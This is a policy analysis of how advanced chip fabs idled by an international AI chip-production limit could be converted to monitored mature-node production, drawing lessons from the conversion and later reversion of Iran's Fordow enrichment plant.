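# Converting advanced chip fabs to monitored mature-node production under an AI treaty

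## AI chip limits, idle fabs and the option of conversion

Converting an advanced chip fab means changing its equipment and process so that it makes older, simpler chips for cars, power electronics and connected devices. Several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit production of the chips that AI systems run on. A strict limit would leave some of the world's most advanced fabs without enough permitted work. Their owners would have to decide what to do with the machines, and the other parties to the agreement would want assurance that nobody could quickly switch them back. One option is conversion under inspection, similar to the plan in the 2015 nuclear deal to turn Iran's Fordow enrichment plant into a research centre. The main AI treaty drafts cover conversion in a sentence or two and leave the details open.

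### How a fab makes chips

A fab starts with wafers, thin discs of silicon that in advanced production measure 12 inches across. Machines lay a film of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive layer, project a pattern onto it and etch away the unwanted parts. They repeat this cycle dozens of times, until billions of transistors and the wiring between them cover the disc. The projection step, called lithography, mostly uses DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines, but the finest layers call for EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The fab then tests the wafer and cuts it into separate chips, or dies. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Fab owners state their capacity in wafers per month.

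A node is a generation of chip manufacturing process. The industry labels nodes in nanometres, although the label does not give the physical size of every feature, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Advanced nodes are 7-nanometre class or finer, and mature nodes are usually 28 nanometres or coarser. Each new node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less energy per calculation. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design and holds roughly 90% of the world's advanced capacity, expects its 2028 process to use 25 to 30% less power than its 2-nanometre process at the same speed.

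Those gains matter more for AI accelerators, chips built to train and run AI models, than for almost any other product. An accelerator performs vast numbers of multiplications in parallel, and a data centre with a fixed power supply gets more computation out of a more efficient chip. The accelerator also needs data fast enough to keep its circuits busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies that data from stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package. *AI chip supply chain constraints*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists three critical inputs for a frontier accelerator: a processor die from a 3- to 5-nanometre line, HBM, and an advanced packaging process called CoWoS that joins the two.

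### What the treaty drafts provide for fabs

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants states to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, with an Executive Council and a technical body to coordinate inspections. Under Article VI, inspectors would track each new AI chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored data centre, and any fab where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. Paragraph 7 would also let the council cap annual AI chip production. The stated purpose is to prevent "excess chip production capacity that could enable rapid breakout", meaning a rush to build superintelligence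 before anyone else can stop it. The cap is intended to allow for replacing old chips and for modest growth, but the draft gives no figure.

A cap on output keeps a state from stockpiling chips and, over the years, removes the reason to build more fabs. But existing fabs would keep their machines, so in the short run a low cap would leave them with idle capacity to make AI chips, which is what the cap's drafters fear.

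Paragraph 3 of the MIRI text comes closest to providing for conversion. If an owner decommissions or repurposes a monitored fab, the technical body oversees the work and, once satisfied, ends the monitoring. Ending it makes sense for a demolished fab, but a converted fab may still have its clean room, power supply, engineers and perhaps lithography machines, so its owner could start converting it back to advanced production after the inspectors left. Mature-node production with inspectors permanently on site would therefore go beyond what the MIRI text requires.

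Scher and colleagues also describe a fallback in the notes to an earlier version of the text, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If states could not track production and prevent smuggling, they could ban new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would still have to confirm that each fab made only other kinds of chip or had closed. The drafters prefer monitored production because a ban would lose the benefits of running existing AI services on new chips.

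*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines a "Chip Production Moratorium", a global pause on new AI computing hardware, and grades the technical readiness of the tools it would need. It rates the verifiable shutdown of a fab "high", meaning that there is no technological hurdle, since satellites and electricity data can show that a plant has stopped operating. It rates inspections of working fabs, for instance to enforce a maximum output or a list of authorised designs, only "medium". A converted fab belongs in the second category because it still draws power, takes deliveries and ships wafers, so satellite and electricity data would not be enough to confirm that it was complying.

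Other drafts add little on this point. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found production caps in two and fab inspections in three others. Their categories do not include conversion, but they argue that states could halt new production in the worst case, because there are only a handful of advanced fabs, packaging plants and HBM makers.

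### How much capacity a limit would strand

There is no excess advanced fab capacity at present. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026) puts TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity at 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, which is still too little to meet orders. TrendForce (2026) gives about 130,000 for the start of the year. In July, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he expected very strong demand until 2029 or 2030. In October he still saw no sign of a slowdown in AI demand, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026). Any excess would therefore come from a treaty limit, and a later limit would idle more capacity because TSMC keeps building. According to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), TSMC is adding three 3-nanometre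 fabs, plans another in Tainan for 2028, and expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027.

How much fab capacity a limit on AI chips would free depends on AI's share of wafers, and revenue figures are a poor guide to that share. In the third quarter of 2026, the 3-nanometre process brought in 33% of TSMC's sales and the 5-nanometre process 28%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. High-performance computing made up 68% of sales, but that category includes much besides AI.

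Epoch AI calculated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used about 12% of the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers in 2025. With a supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers that year, that is 32,000 to 35,000 a month. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, written for the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) forecast that AI will use just under 60% of 3-nanometre wafers in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Part of the gap arises because Epoch AI counted only accelerators, across the whole 3- to 5-nanometre range, whereas Chiam and colleagues looked only at 3 nanometres and included the ordinary processors and networking chips that go into AI servers. Most of it, however, comes from the move of every main accelerator family to 3 nanometres in 2026.

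The 60% share of the mid-2026 capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month is 96,000 to 105,000 AI wafers. AI probably also takes at least as many 5-nanometre wafers as in 2025, because Chiam and colleagues expect Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which use that family of processes, to outsell the newer 3-nanometre Rubin in 2026. If AI's use of 5-nanometre wafers stays at Epoch AI's monthly figure for 2025, the total is about 130,000 to 140,000.

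| Basis of the estimate | AI wafers a month | Freed by a 50% cut | Freed by a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 3–5 nm, accelerators of four designers | 32,000–35,000 | 16,000–18,000 | 29,000–32,000 |
| 2026, 3 nm only, all AI-related chips | 96,000–105,000 | 48,000–53,000 | 86,000–95,000 |
| 2026, 3 nm and 5 nm together | 128,000–140,000 | 64,000–70,000 | 115,000–126,000 |
| 2027 share of 3 nm, at mid-2026 capacity | 138,000–151,000 | 69,000–75,000 | 124,000–135,000 |

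The third row is the best guide to a limit that took effect now. In the methodology for its dataset on chip components, Epoch AI estimates that TSMC shipped 576,000 5-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or 192,000 a month. Adding the 3-nanometre lines brings the total to about 350,000 to 370,000 wafers a month. A 90% cut in AI chip production would free about a third of them, and a 50% cut a little under a fifth. TSMC shipped 4.476 million wafers across all nodes in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026), so even the 90% cut would affect only about 8% of its total volume.

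These numbers are rough and could be too high or too low. A treaty might cap accelerators but not server processors, which would shrink the excess, though many of those processors would lose their market without the accelerators they work alongside. The table omits 2-nanometre lines, which some accelerators have begun to use, and fabs outside TSMC, including Chinese ones. It also covers only logic wafers, not memory or packaging. In 2025 the four big designers took over 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging by value, so a limit would hit those plants proportionally harder. HBM makers could adapt more easily, since they can shift wafers to ordinary memory, which is in short supply.

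### Breakout time

Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the time between the moment a group starts trying to create a superintelligence and the moment it succeeds. For nuclear programmes, analysts use the term for the time a state would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In general it runs from a decision to leave or break an agreement to some militarily or strategically significant output. Where fabs are concerned, the relevant output is a large enough stock of new accelerators, and the time to reach it breaks down as

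T = r + p + N/q

where r is the time needed to get a line making AI chips again, p the time from the first wafer to the first finished accelerator, N the number of accelerators the state wants and q its monthly output.

If the idle capacity is large, it could produce many AI chips quickly once restarted. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 437,000 wafers due to go into 3-nanometre phone chips in 2026 would make about 0.7 million Rubin processors, or roughly six per wafer. At that rate, the 3-nanometre lines idled by a 50% cut could produce some 300,000 Rubin processors a month, provided that the supply of high-bandwidth memory and packaging kept up. The MIRI draft would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, which its drafters calculate would take 16 of Nvidia's older H100 chips two years. A cluster of 300,000 chips no better than the H100 would take about an hour,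 if its owner could network them well enough. The threshold is deliberately low, and superintelligence would presumably take far more computation, but one or two months of output would still be a formidable stock of chips.

A treaty can do little about p. A wafer spends about three months in an advanced fab, and Epoch AI allows about ten more weeks for packaging and shipment. It has more influence over r, which depends on what has happened to the fab in the meantime. MIRI's *Summary* explains that a state lawfully leaving the MIRI agreement would have to give 12 months' notice, which the other parties could use to strip it of the capacity to pursue superintelligence. If a state cheated without giving notice, r would be most of the warning the other parties had.

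### The choices for an idle line

The cheapest course is to keep making permitted advanced chips, such as phone and laptop processors. The line would keep running, and customers crowded out by AI orders would get their wafers back. Inspectors could identify AI chips by their large HBM capacity and specialised matrix-multiplication circuits. But the market is too small. Phone chips will use about 36,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in 2026, so demand for them would have to more than double to absorb a 50% cut, and Chiam and colleagues expect phone sales to fall. More seriously, r would be close to zero. Analysts already treat phone and accelerator wafers as interchangeable when they ask where more AI chips could come from.

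Idling the fab makes verification easy, for the reasons Barnett and colleagues give. It also preserves the plant for when states agree that AI development is safe to resume, but a state that changes its mind about the treaty could use it too. Meanwhile, the owner pays for a plant that earns nothing, and engineers leave.

Destroying the equipment gives the longest breakout time. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent in arms control, where states declared 97 production facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention and have verifiably destroyed most of them. In discussing whether to destroy existing AI chips, they also note that a rogue actor would then have to rebuild chip production, which would be slow and conspicuous. That is true only if the fabs are destroyed too. However, destroying the fabs would be an enormous loss and hard to reverse, and the same production lines make chips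 that nobody wants to restrict.

Conversion aims for some of the delay that destruction would bring while keeping the fab open. Removing the most specialised machines, retuning the rest and moving the staff onto another product should all lengthen r. The owner keeps some income, which may decide whether governments and companies accept a limit, and inspectors have a standing reason to be in the building. However, a working factory is harder to monitor than an idle one. Demand for the converted fab's chips is not assured either. TSMC is already converting 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work because customers are queuing for it, whereas Wei told analysts in July that demand for commodity mature-node chips, outside areas such as power management and image sensors, was "not that strong".

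## How Fordow was converted and how enrichment returned

Fordow is the main precedent for converting a sensitive plant to civilian work under inspection. Iran built it in secret, inside a mountain near Qom, to enrich uranium. In 2015 Iran agreed to make it a research centre in return for sanctions relief, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The arrangement held for almost four years. Iran resumed enrichment there in November 2019, three days after connecting a cylinder of uranium gas to machines that the deal had left in place.

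### Enrichment and cascades

Natural uranium is more than 99% uranium-238 and less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Power stations need 3 to 5%, according to The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme*, and weapons need about 90%.

Enrichment plants feed a uranium gas, uranium hexafluoride (UF6), into centrifuges, which are upright cylinders with a rotor spinning inside at very high speed. The slightly heavier uranium-238 molecules drift towards the wall, so the gas nearer the centre comes out a little richer in uranium-235. Because a single centrifuge achieves very little, engineers pipe many of them together into a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next. Each cascade that the deal left at Fordow had 174 IR-1 centrifuges, Iran's first-generation model.

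### The terms for Fordow

*Annex I*, the nuclear part of the deal, published by the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out Fordow's conversion in paragraphs 44 to 51. Before the deal, the plant held about 3,000 centrifuges, of which some 700 were enriching uranium, according to *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline* (Chin and Lincy, 2017). The deal let Iran keep 1,044 of the 3,000, in six cascades in one of the plant's two wings.

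Iran, in partnership with Russia, would adapt two cascades that had never contained uranium gas to make stable isotopes, which are non-radioactive forms of an element. It had to disconnect them from the main uranium feed and move most of their gas pipework into storage at Fordow, under continuous monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate. Two more cascades would stand idle, and the remaining two would keep spinning without uranium until the isotope cascades were ready, then stop. These four cascades kept all their equipment except the pipes that had let cascades work in tandem. Iran could take centrifuges from them to replace failed machines in the isotope work.

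Iran had to remove everything else. It first removed the centrifuges, gas pipes, valves, pressure gauges and frequency inverters (which control the motors' speed), then the electrical cabling, control cabinets and vacuum pumps. In the second wing, it also removed the blocks the centrifuges stood on. Iran moved all of this, including about 2,000 centrifuges, to Hall B at Natanz, its larger enrichment site, where the IAEA monitored it continuously.

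The deal barred Iran for 15 years from enriching uranium at Fordow, doing research on enrichment there or keeping any nuclear material on the site. Inspectors could visit regularly, and daily if they asked. They would also measure the uranium left from earlier operations as a baseline for later checks. The Joint Commission, made up of the parties to the deal, would hear about each research project in advance.

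These terms lasted 15 years from 16 January 2016, so Iran could lawfully have resumed enrichment at Fordow in January 2031. Its negotiating partners were seeking a delay, and Iran kept a plant that could one day enrich again.

### Idle, stored and disabled equipment

Paragraph 41 of the same annex imposed much harsher terms on one IR-1 cascade in the pilot plant at Natanz. Iran kept the centrifuges but had to make them inoperable. It removed the rotors, injected epoxy resin into the pipes that carried gas in and out, and took away the controls and the electrical systems for vacuum, power and cooling. The IAEA then had to verify the result. Iran also agreed to pour concrete into the openings of the reactor vessel at Arak, a site that could have produced plutonium.

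The negotiators could choose among several degrees of shutdown, and they chose the mildest ones for the machines that stayed at Fordow. In the table, the work needed to restart is inferred from the parts Iran had to remove.

| Condition | Equipment | What stayed in place | Work needed before enriching again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning without uranium | Two cascades at Fordow | Everything except the tandem links | Connect a gas supply and prepare the machines |
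| Idle | Two cascades at Fordow | Everything except the tandem links | Restart the machines, then proceed as above |
| Set aside for isotopes | Two cascades at Fordow | Centrifuges and a line to maintain the vacuum | Fetch the pipework from storage on site and reconnect the feed |
| Stored | About 2,000 centrifuges from Fordow | Nothing | Bring back and reinstall machines, pipes, pumps, cables and controls |
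| Disabled | One cascade at Natanz | Centrifuges without rotors, pipes full of resin | Fit rotors, replace the pipes and rebuild the controls |

Disabling a machine gains little time if its owner has replacements. Hall B held thousands of intact IR-1 centrifuges, and the deal allowed Iran to use spares from there to replace failed machines at Natanz. Filling the pipes of a single cascade with resin was therefore an obstacle mainly while the IAEA could monitor the stored centrifuges.

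Storage also proved reversible. Paragraphs 33 and 34 required Iran to store two 164-machine cascades of more advanced centrifuges, one of IR-2m machines and one of IR-4s, in Hall B. In September 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would no longer observe the deal's limits on research. By 11 November, according to the Arms Control Association's *New IAEA Report Details Iran's Retaliatory Moves*, cascades of 164 IR-2 and 164 IR-4 machines were producing enriched uranium at Natanz. These may well have been the stored machines.

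### Four days in November 2019

Iran breached the deal while still a party to it. The United States withdrew in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and a year later Iran began to reduce its compliance in steps. Rouhani announced the fourth step, at Fordow, on 5 November 2019 and argued that Iran had "no other choice" (Davenport, 2019, *Iran Newly Breaches Nuclear Deal*).

The same day, Iran wrote to the IAEA and asked for inspectors to be at Fordow the next day. On 6 November, according to the IAEA's *November 2019 Board Report* (2019), inspectors verified that a cylinder of natural UF6 had arrived from Natanz and that Iran had connected it to the two cascades that had been spinning since 16 January 2016. The first gas was for passivation, a preparatory step before enrichment. The inspectors found the idle cascades still idle and the isotope cascades unchanged.

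According to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, or AEOI (2019), staff moved 2,000 kilograms of UF6, carried out a final round of vacuum pumping, checked the valves, control systems and automation, started the equipment that collects the product and completed passivation. Then they fed in the gas, with IAEA representatives supervising. None of these steps involved installing a centrifuge. Enrichment began on 9 November, four days after the announcement.

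The spinning cascades were available because the civilian project was late. The annex allowed Iran to keep them running only until the isotope cascades were ready, but set no deadline for that. Work on the isotope cascades began in 2017, and in November 2019 the IAEA still described them as machines "which are to be modified". By then, 348 centrifuges had been kept at operating speed for nearly four years under a clause meant to cover a transition.

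Iran's atomic agency announced on 6 November that 696 centrifuges, or four cascades, would enrich uranium, so it intended to restart the two idle cascades too. It planned to enrich to 4.5% uranium-235, slightly above the 3.67% that the deal allowed elsewhere.

Restarting enrichment at Fordow did not bring Iran much closer to a bomb at first. Davenport estimated that it added about 15% to Iran's enrichment capacity. Iran had 372 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and needed roughly 1,050 kilograms as feedstock for one weapon. The Arms Control Association calculated that Iran could close the gap in just over four months if it produced five kilograms a day. In the breakout formula, r was a matter of days, but Iran's small output and stockpile kept T at several months. The United States worried more about the location, because bombs would have difficulty reaching centrifuges under a mountain.

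### The end of the isotope project

The deal obliged the other parties to help with the conversion, and the US government had continued to waive its sanctions so that foreign companies could take part. It renewed the waiver on 31 October 2019. On 18 November Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, announced that the waiver would end on 15 December and told Iran to reverse its activity at Fordow immediately.

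In early December TVEL, the nuclear fuel subsidiary of Russia's state company Rosatom, suspended its work adapting the two isotope cascades to produce xenon and tellurium for medicine. According to World Nuclear News' *Russia suspends Fordow project in Iran*, TVEL called the project "technologically impossible" once uranium gas (UF6) was back in the same room. Traces of the gas in the air and on the equipment would have made the isotopes unfit for medical use. Iran would have to dismantle the enriching cascades and thoroughly clean the premises before work could resume. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, also blamed the end of the waiver and described the suspension as time to study the effects of the American measures.

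Iran had apparently hoped to enrich uranium and produce stable isotopes at Fordow at the same time. Its atomic agency reserved 348 centrifuges for isotopes on the day it connected the uranium supply. In AEOI's *Mr. Kamalvandi Offers Explanation on Stable Isotopes Project Implementation* (2019), the agency's spokesman acknowledged that running both processes in one hall was difficult and confirmed that the conversion had stopped.

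At Arak, by contrast, Iran had done nothing to revive the reactor's original design, the Arms Control Association noted in November 2019. In December Iran was still building the redesigned version and said the work was on schedule. Unlike Fordow, Arak had an old core vessel full of concrete, foreign partners still at work, and a US waiver that had survived. It is hard to tell which of these mattered most. But Rouhani stressed that Iran's breaches were reversible, and he offered to undo them if the country could again export oil and metals and use foreign banks. A government applying pressure this way will prefer steps it can take quickly and reverse later, and Fordow's spinning cascades suited that far better than a new reactor core would have.

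### Higher enrichment, air strikes and lost access

Iran later raised the enrichment level at Fordow to 20% and then 60%. When inspectors last visited, on 10 June 2025, the plant was making uranium enriched up to 5%, 20% and 60%, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The six IR-1 cascades were still in their wing. The other wing, which Iran had stripped to the mounting blocks under the deal, held up to 870 of the much newer IR-6 centrifuges. On 12 June Iran told the IAEA that it intended to replace the IR-1s with IR-6s.

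Stripping the second wing therefore delayed enrichment there by years, whereas the cascades left spinning resumed enriching in days. Enrichment eventually returned to the second wing because Iran still had the hall, the engineers and the workshops to build better machines.

Israel began attacking Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, dropping 30,000-pound bunker-busting bombs. The IAEA expects Fordow suffered very significant damage. Iranian officials have since acknowledged that enrichment stopped because of the damage to Fordow and Natanz, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

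Accounts conflict, but the more detailed evidence suggests that Fordow was probably not struck again in the first months of the war that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) lists it with Natanz and Isfahan among the sites the two countries struck in both 2025 and 2026. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, records attacks or damage at Natanz, the Bushehr power station site and a heavy-water plant, but none at Fordow. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reports that the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, found little new damage to the enrichment plants in satellite images, because the attackers had concentrated on sites for developing weapons. The fighting continued after June, so a later attack on Fordow remains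 possible.

Inspectors were losing sight of the programme long before the bombing. In February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its JCPOA commitments altogether, which ended many of the extra inspections. In June 2022 it removed all the cameras and other monitoring equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency could still visit Fordow, but it lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran had, and it does not expect to be able to reconstruct the record.

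After the strikes the IAEA lost access to Fordow too. Iran suspended cooperation by law in July 2025, accepted new inspection procedures that September and cancelled them in November. The IAEA saw activity at Fordow by satellite early in 2026 but could not establish its purpose, Newsday reported. In October 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council that he had seen no attempt to repair any of the damaged plants. On 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. Four days later Western governments complained that for a year and a half nobody had been able to account for Iran's highly enriched uranium (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). The last estimate, from June 2025, was 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for up to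 ten weapons if enriched further.

### Lessons for converted plants

The conversion worked while the wider deal lasted. The IAEA verified Iran's commitments from January 2016, and Iran's breakout time rose from two or three months in 2013 to twelve months. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow only after the United States had left the deal. Fordow is therefore weak evidence that converted plants always revert, but much stronger evidence that a plant may revert when one side withdraws the benefits it gave in return for conversion.

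How quickly enrichment returned depended largely on the equipment left in place. Like the Fordow paragraphs, a treaty on fabs would need to list each machine and state its condition, and it would need to set deadlines for anything temporary. For example, an owner might be allowed to keep an advanced line running on test wafers until its mature-node replacement passed qualification, the tests that show a process is reliable enough for customers. Delays in qualification would then keep the advanced line ready for AI chips, much as delays with the isotopes kept centrifuges spinning at Fordow.

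The removed equipment was stored in Iran, in Hall B, where the IAEA's seals and cameras depended on Iran's continued consent. Keeping it there remained a risk after the deal ended. CSIS's *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) reports an Israeli intelligence claim that Iran moved centrifuges and parts into another underground site, Pickaxe Mountain, in autumn 2025. The claim has not been independently confirmed, and nobody can refute it because inspectors no longer know what Iran has. Storing lithography machines in a third country would avoid much of this problem.

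Inspectors performed well at Fordow. They were present when the cylinder arrived, and the IAEA's governing board had a report on 7 November, two days before enrichment began. The other governments responded with statements and a reminder that they could start the deal's dispute procedure, which could eventually have restored UN sanctions but could not have stopped gas from flowing that week. The 12 months' notice of withdrawal in the MIRI draft would not have helped here either, because Iran never gave notice and broke the deal one term at a time while staying in it. Warning is useful only if the other parties can act on it in time.

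The civilian project gave Iran little reason to hold back. After nearly four years it had no finished product, and it relied on one Russian contractor and on a waiver that Washington could cancel. Rouhani's demands concerned oil, metals and banking. If Fordow had been supplying hospitals in Iran and abroad by 2019, contaminating the hall would have done visible harm. That probably would not have outweighed Iran's wish to put pressure on the other parties, because the sanctions cost it much more. A converted fab should be making products that customers depend on before the agreement comes under strain, and whether it can will depend partly on who pays in the early years.

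### Where the comparison with a fab fails

Uranium for power stations and for bombs is enriched by the same process, and most of the work of reaching weapons grade is done by the time the uranium is enriched to a few per cent. A stock of reactor fuel therefore reduces the work needed to make a weapon. Mature-node chips cannot be turned into AI accelerators, however many a fab stockpiles. A fab that broke its commitments would have to start from blank wafers and wait months for its first accelerators, whereas Fordow's cascades began adding to Iran's stock of enriched uranium as soon as gas flowed through them.

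Centrifuges are also far easier to replace than the machines in an advanced fab. Iran built its own, and by 2025 it had more than 20,000 in its enrichment plants. Only one company makes EUV machines, so removing or disabling them could delay a return to advanced production for much longer than resin and missing rotors delayed Iran's return to enrichment. This assumes that the state could not buy replacements or make do with DUV machines.

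Other differences would make cheating easier at a converted fab than at Fordow. Uranium gas spoiled the isotope work in the same hall, so Iran could not enrich there and keep its civilian project. Advanced fabs routinely run many designs on the same machines, so an owner might process AI wafers among permitted ones without harming the legitimate business. Uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can find, sometimes at undeclared sites, whereas a silicon wafer leaves no comparable trace of its design once it has left the building.

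The owner of a converted fab would have stronger economic incentives than Iran had at Fordow, both to keep the fab converted and to revert. Fordow's 1,044 remaining centrifuges were a small part of Iran's enrichment capacity and earned nothing. A converted fab would have paying customers, which might make its civilian work worth protecting, but AI chips would have customers too. Iran returned to enrichment only after a political dispute, whereas a chip company might want to return to accelerators simply because they sell for more.

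## Which machines in an advanced fab can make mature-node chips

The owner of a converted fab would want to keep as much of its equipment as possible. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, estimated that equipment makes up about 80% of the initial cost of a fab. Most of this equipment could work on a 28-nanometre line, the main exception being the EUV scanners, which aren't needed at 28 nanometres. But most of the machines that stay could also go back to making advanced chips, which is a problem for a treaty.

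Fab owners keep their equipment lists private, but simulations give an idea of how much equipment a fab uses. *A New High-Volume/Low-Mix Simulation Testbed for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hassoun, Kopp and colleagues, 2019) models a fab with 105 types of machine. The four researchers, one of whom worked at Intel, did not copy a real factory but wanted practitioners to find the model realistic. One of the fab's two products goes through 632 steps. The simulated fab has 366 processing chambers for plasma etching, 73 units for heat treatment and 61 for laying down insulating films.

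### Lithography

Scanners project each pattern through a plate called a mask, so a wafer needs one scanner pass per mask. When a pattern is too fine for a single exposure, the fab splits it between two or more masks (multi-patterning), which adds passes and further processing after each one.

Foundries (contract chipmakers such as TSMC) adopted EUV mainly to avoid exposing the same layer several times. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* estimates that TSMC's 5-nanometre process uses about 81 masks and would have needed 115 without EUV. TSMC began double patterning at 20 nanometres, according to SemiWiki, which implies that one exposure per layer is enough at 28 and that EUV isn't needed for this purpose there. An EUV scanner could probably print those layers too, but more slowly than a DUV machine. AnandTech's *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020* gives speeds of 175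 wafers an hour for EUV and 300 for DUV. An EUV machine also draws roughly ten times as much power as a DUV immersion machine, according to the Belgian research centre imec. A converted fab would therefore have no technical reason to keep its EUV scanners.

Immersion DUV scanners hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. They still print most layers of every advanced chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*. A 28-nanometre line also needs them for the gates and the tightest wiring, but uses them for far fewer passes per wafer. A converted fab would therefore have more than it needed.

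Dry DUV scanners, which work without water between the lens and the wafer, print coarser layers, such as the upper wiring and the masks that shield parts of the wafer during ion implantation. An advanced fab has some of these scanners, but a mature-node line uses them for a larger share of its work, so they are the machines a converted fab is most likely to be short of.

### Mask counts by node

The size of that shortfall depends on how many masks each process uses, which foundries are reluctant to publish. When TSMC presented its 5-nanometre process at a conference in December 2019, it showed a bar chart of relative mask counts without the numbers. Analysts measured the bars and multiplied by their own estimates for the 16-nanometre process. WikiChip Fuse assumed about 60 masks for that process. Scotten Jones, who models chip manufacturing costs, gave lower counts on SemiWiki, which imply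 about 54. In the table, his 16- and 10-nanometre figures come from applying the chart's ratios to his published estimate for 7 nanometres.

| TSMC process | Masks, WikiChip Fuse | Masks, Jones on SemiWiki |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 60 | 54 |
| 10 nm | 78 | 70 |
| 7 nm, without EUV | 87 | 78 |
| 5 nm, with EUV | 81 | 70 |

McLellan (2020), in *Details of TSMC's IEDM Presentation on N5*, read the same chart by eye and estimated about 75 masks for the 5-nanometre process. The estimates differ by about 15%, which is acceptable for a rough calculation.

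Sources agree more closely on the number of EUV layers. For TSMC's 5-nanometre process, TSMC said more than 10, Jones estimated about 15, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML and TSMC Reveal More Details About 3nm Process Technology* gives a maximum of 14. Patel and Ahmad report 25 for TSMC's first 3-nanometre process and 19 for the version that most customers chose. Samsung uses 20 at 3 nanometres and plans a number in the high twenties at 2 nanometres, according to TrendForce's *Samsung’s 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024). Because newer processes generally use more EUV layers, more of a newer fab's lithography equipment would have no use after conversion.

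A 28-nanometre chip must need fewer masks than the 54 to 60 used at 16 nanometres, because the older process has neither double patterning nor fin-shaped transistors. The model by Hassoun and colleagues includes two products, one with 44 masks and 632 steps and the other with 30 masks and 374 steps. Neither represents a particular node, but 44 masks is a reasonable estimate for a 28-nanometre chip, and the calculation below uses it.

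### The rest of the equipment

Outside lithography, far more of the equipment can work at both advanced and mature nodes. Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, wrote that most machines used for etching, deposition, ion implantation, cleaning and measurement at 7 and even 5 nanometres can "plausibly" work at 28 nanometres too. They were criticising American export controls that let Chinese companies buy such machines for mature-node lines. This is a judgement by industry analysts, and some machines may be less productive on one kind of chip than on the other.

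**Etching.** Advanced chips need more etching steps than mature-node chips because they use multi-patterning and have more layers. A line converted to 28-nanometre production would have more etching capacity than it needed.

**Deposition.** These machines lay down insulators, metals and thin crystalline films. In imec's models of processes from 28 to 2 nanometres, each newer node uses more chemical vapour deposition steps, which form a film from reacting gases. A converted line would still need deposition equipment for many steps. TechInsights' *A review of TSMC 28nm Process Technology* describes a 28-nanometre chip with 12 layers of metal wiring, each of which needs metal and insulation.

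**Ion implantation.** Implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Outside lithography, a converted fab is most likely to run short of these machines, because the flat transistors of a 28-nanometre chip rely more on implants beneath the gate than fin-shaped ones do. Each of these implants generally needs its own mask to protect the rest of the wafer, so extra implants also add work for the dry scanners. In the model by Hassoun and colleagues, implanters are available only about 80% of the time and lose more time whenever they switch gases.

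**Polishing and cleaning.** Polishing machines flatten the wafer between layers, and wet benches rinse it. Finer nodes need many more of both steps, which is why imec estimates that ultrapure water use per wafer rises by a factor of 2.3 from 28 to 2 nanometres. The increase from 28 to 5 nanometres would be smaller, but a converted fab should still have spare machines.

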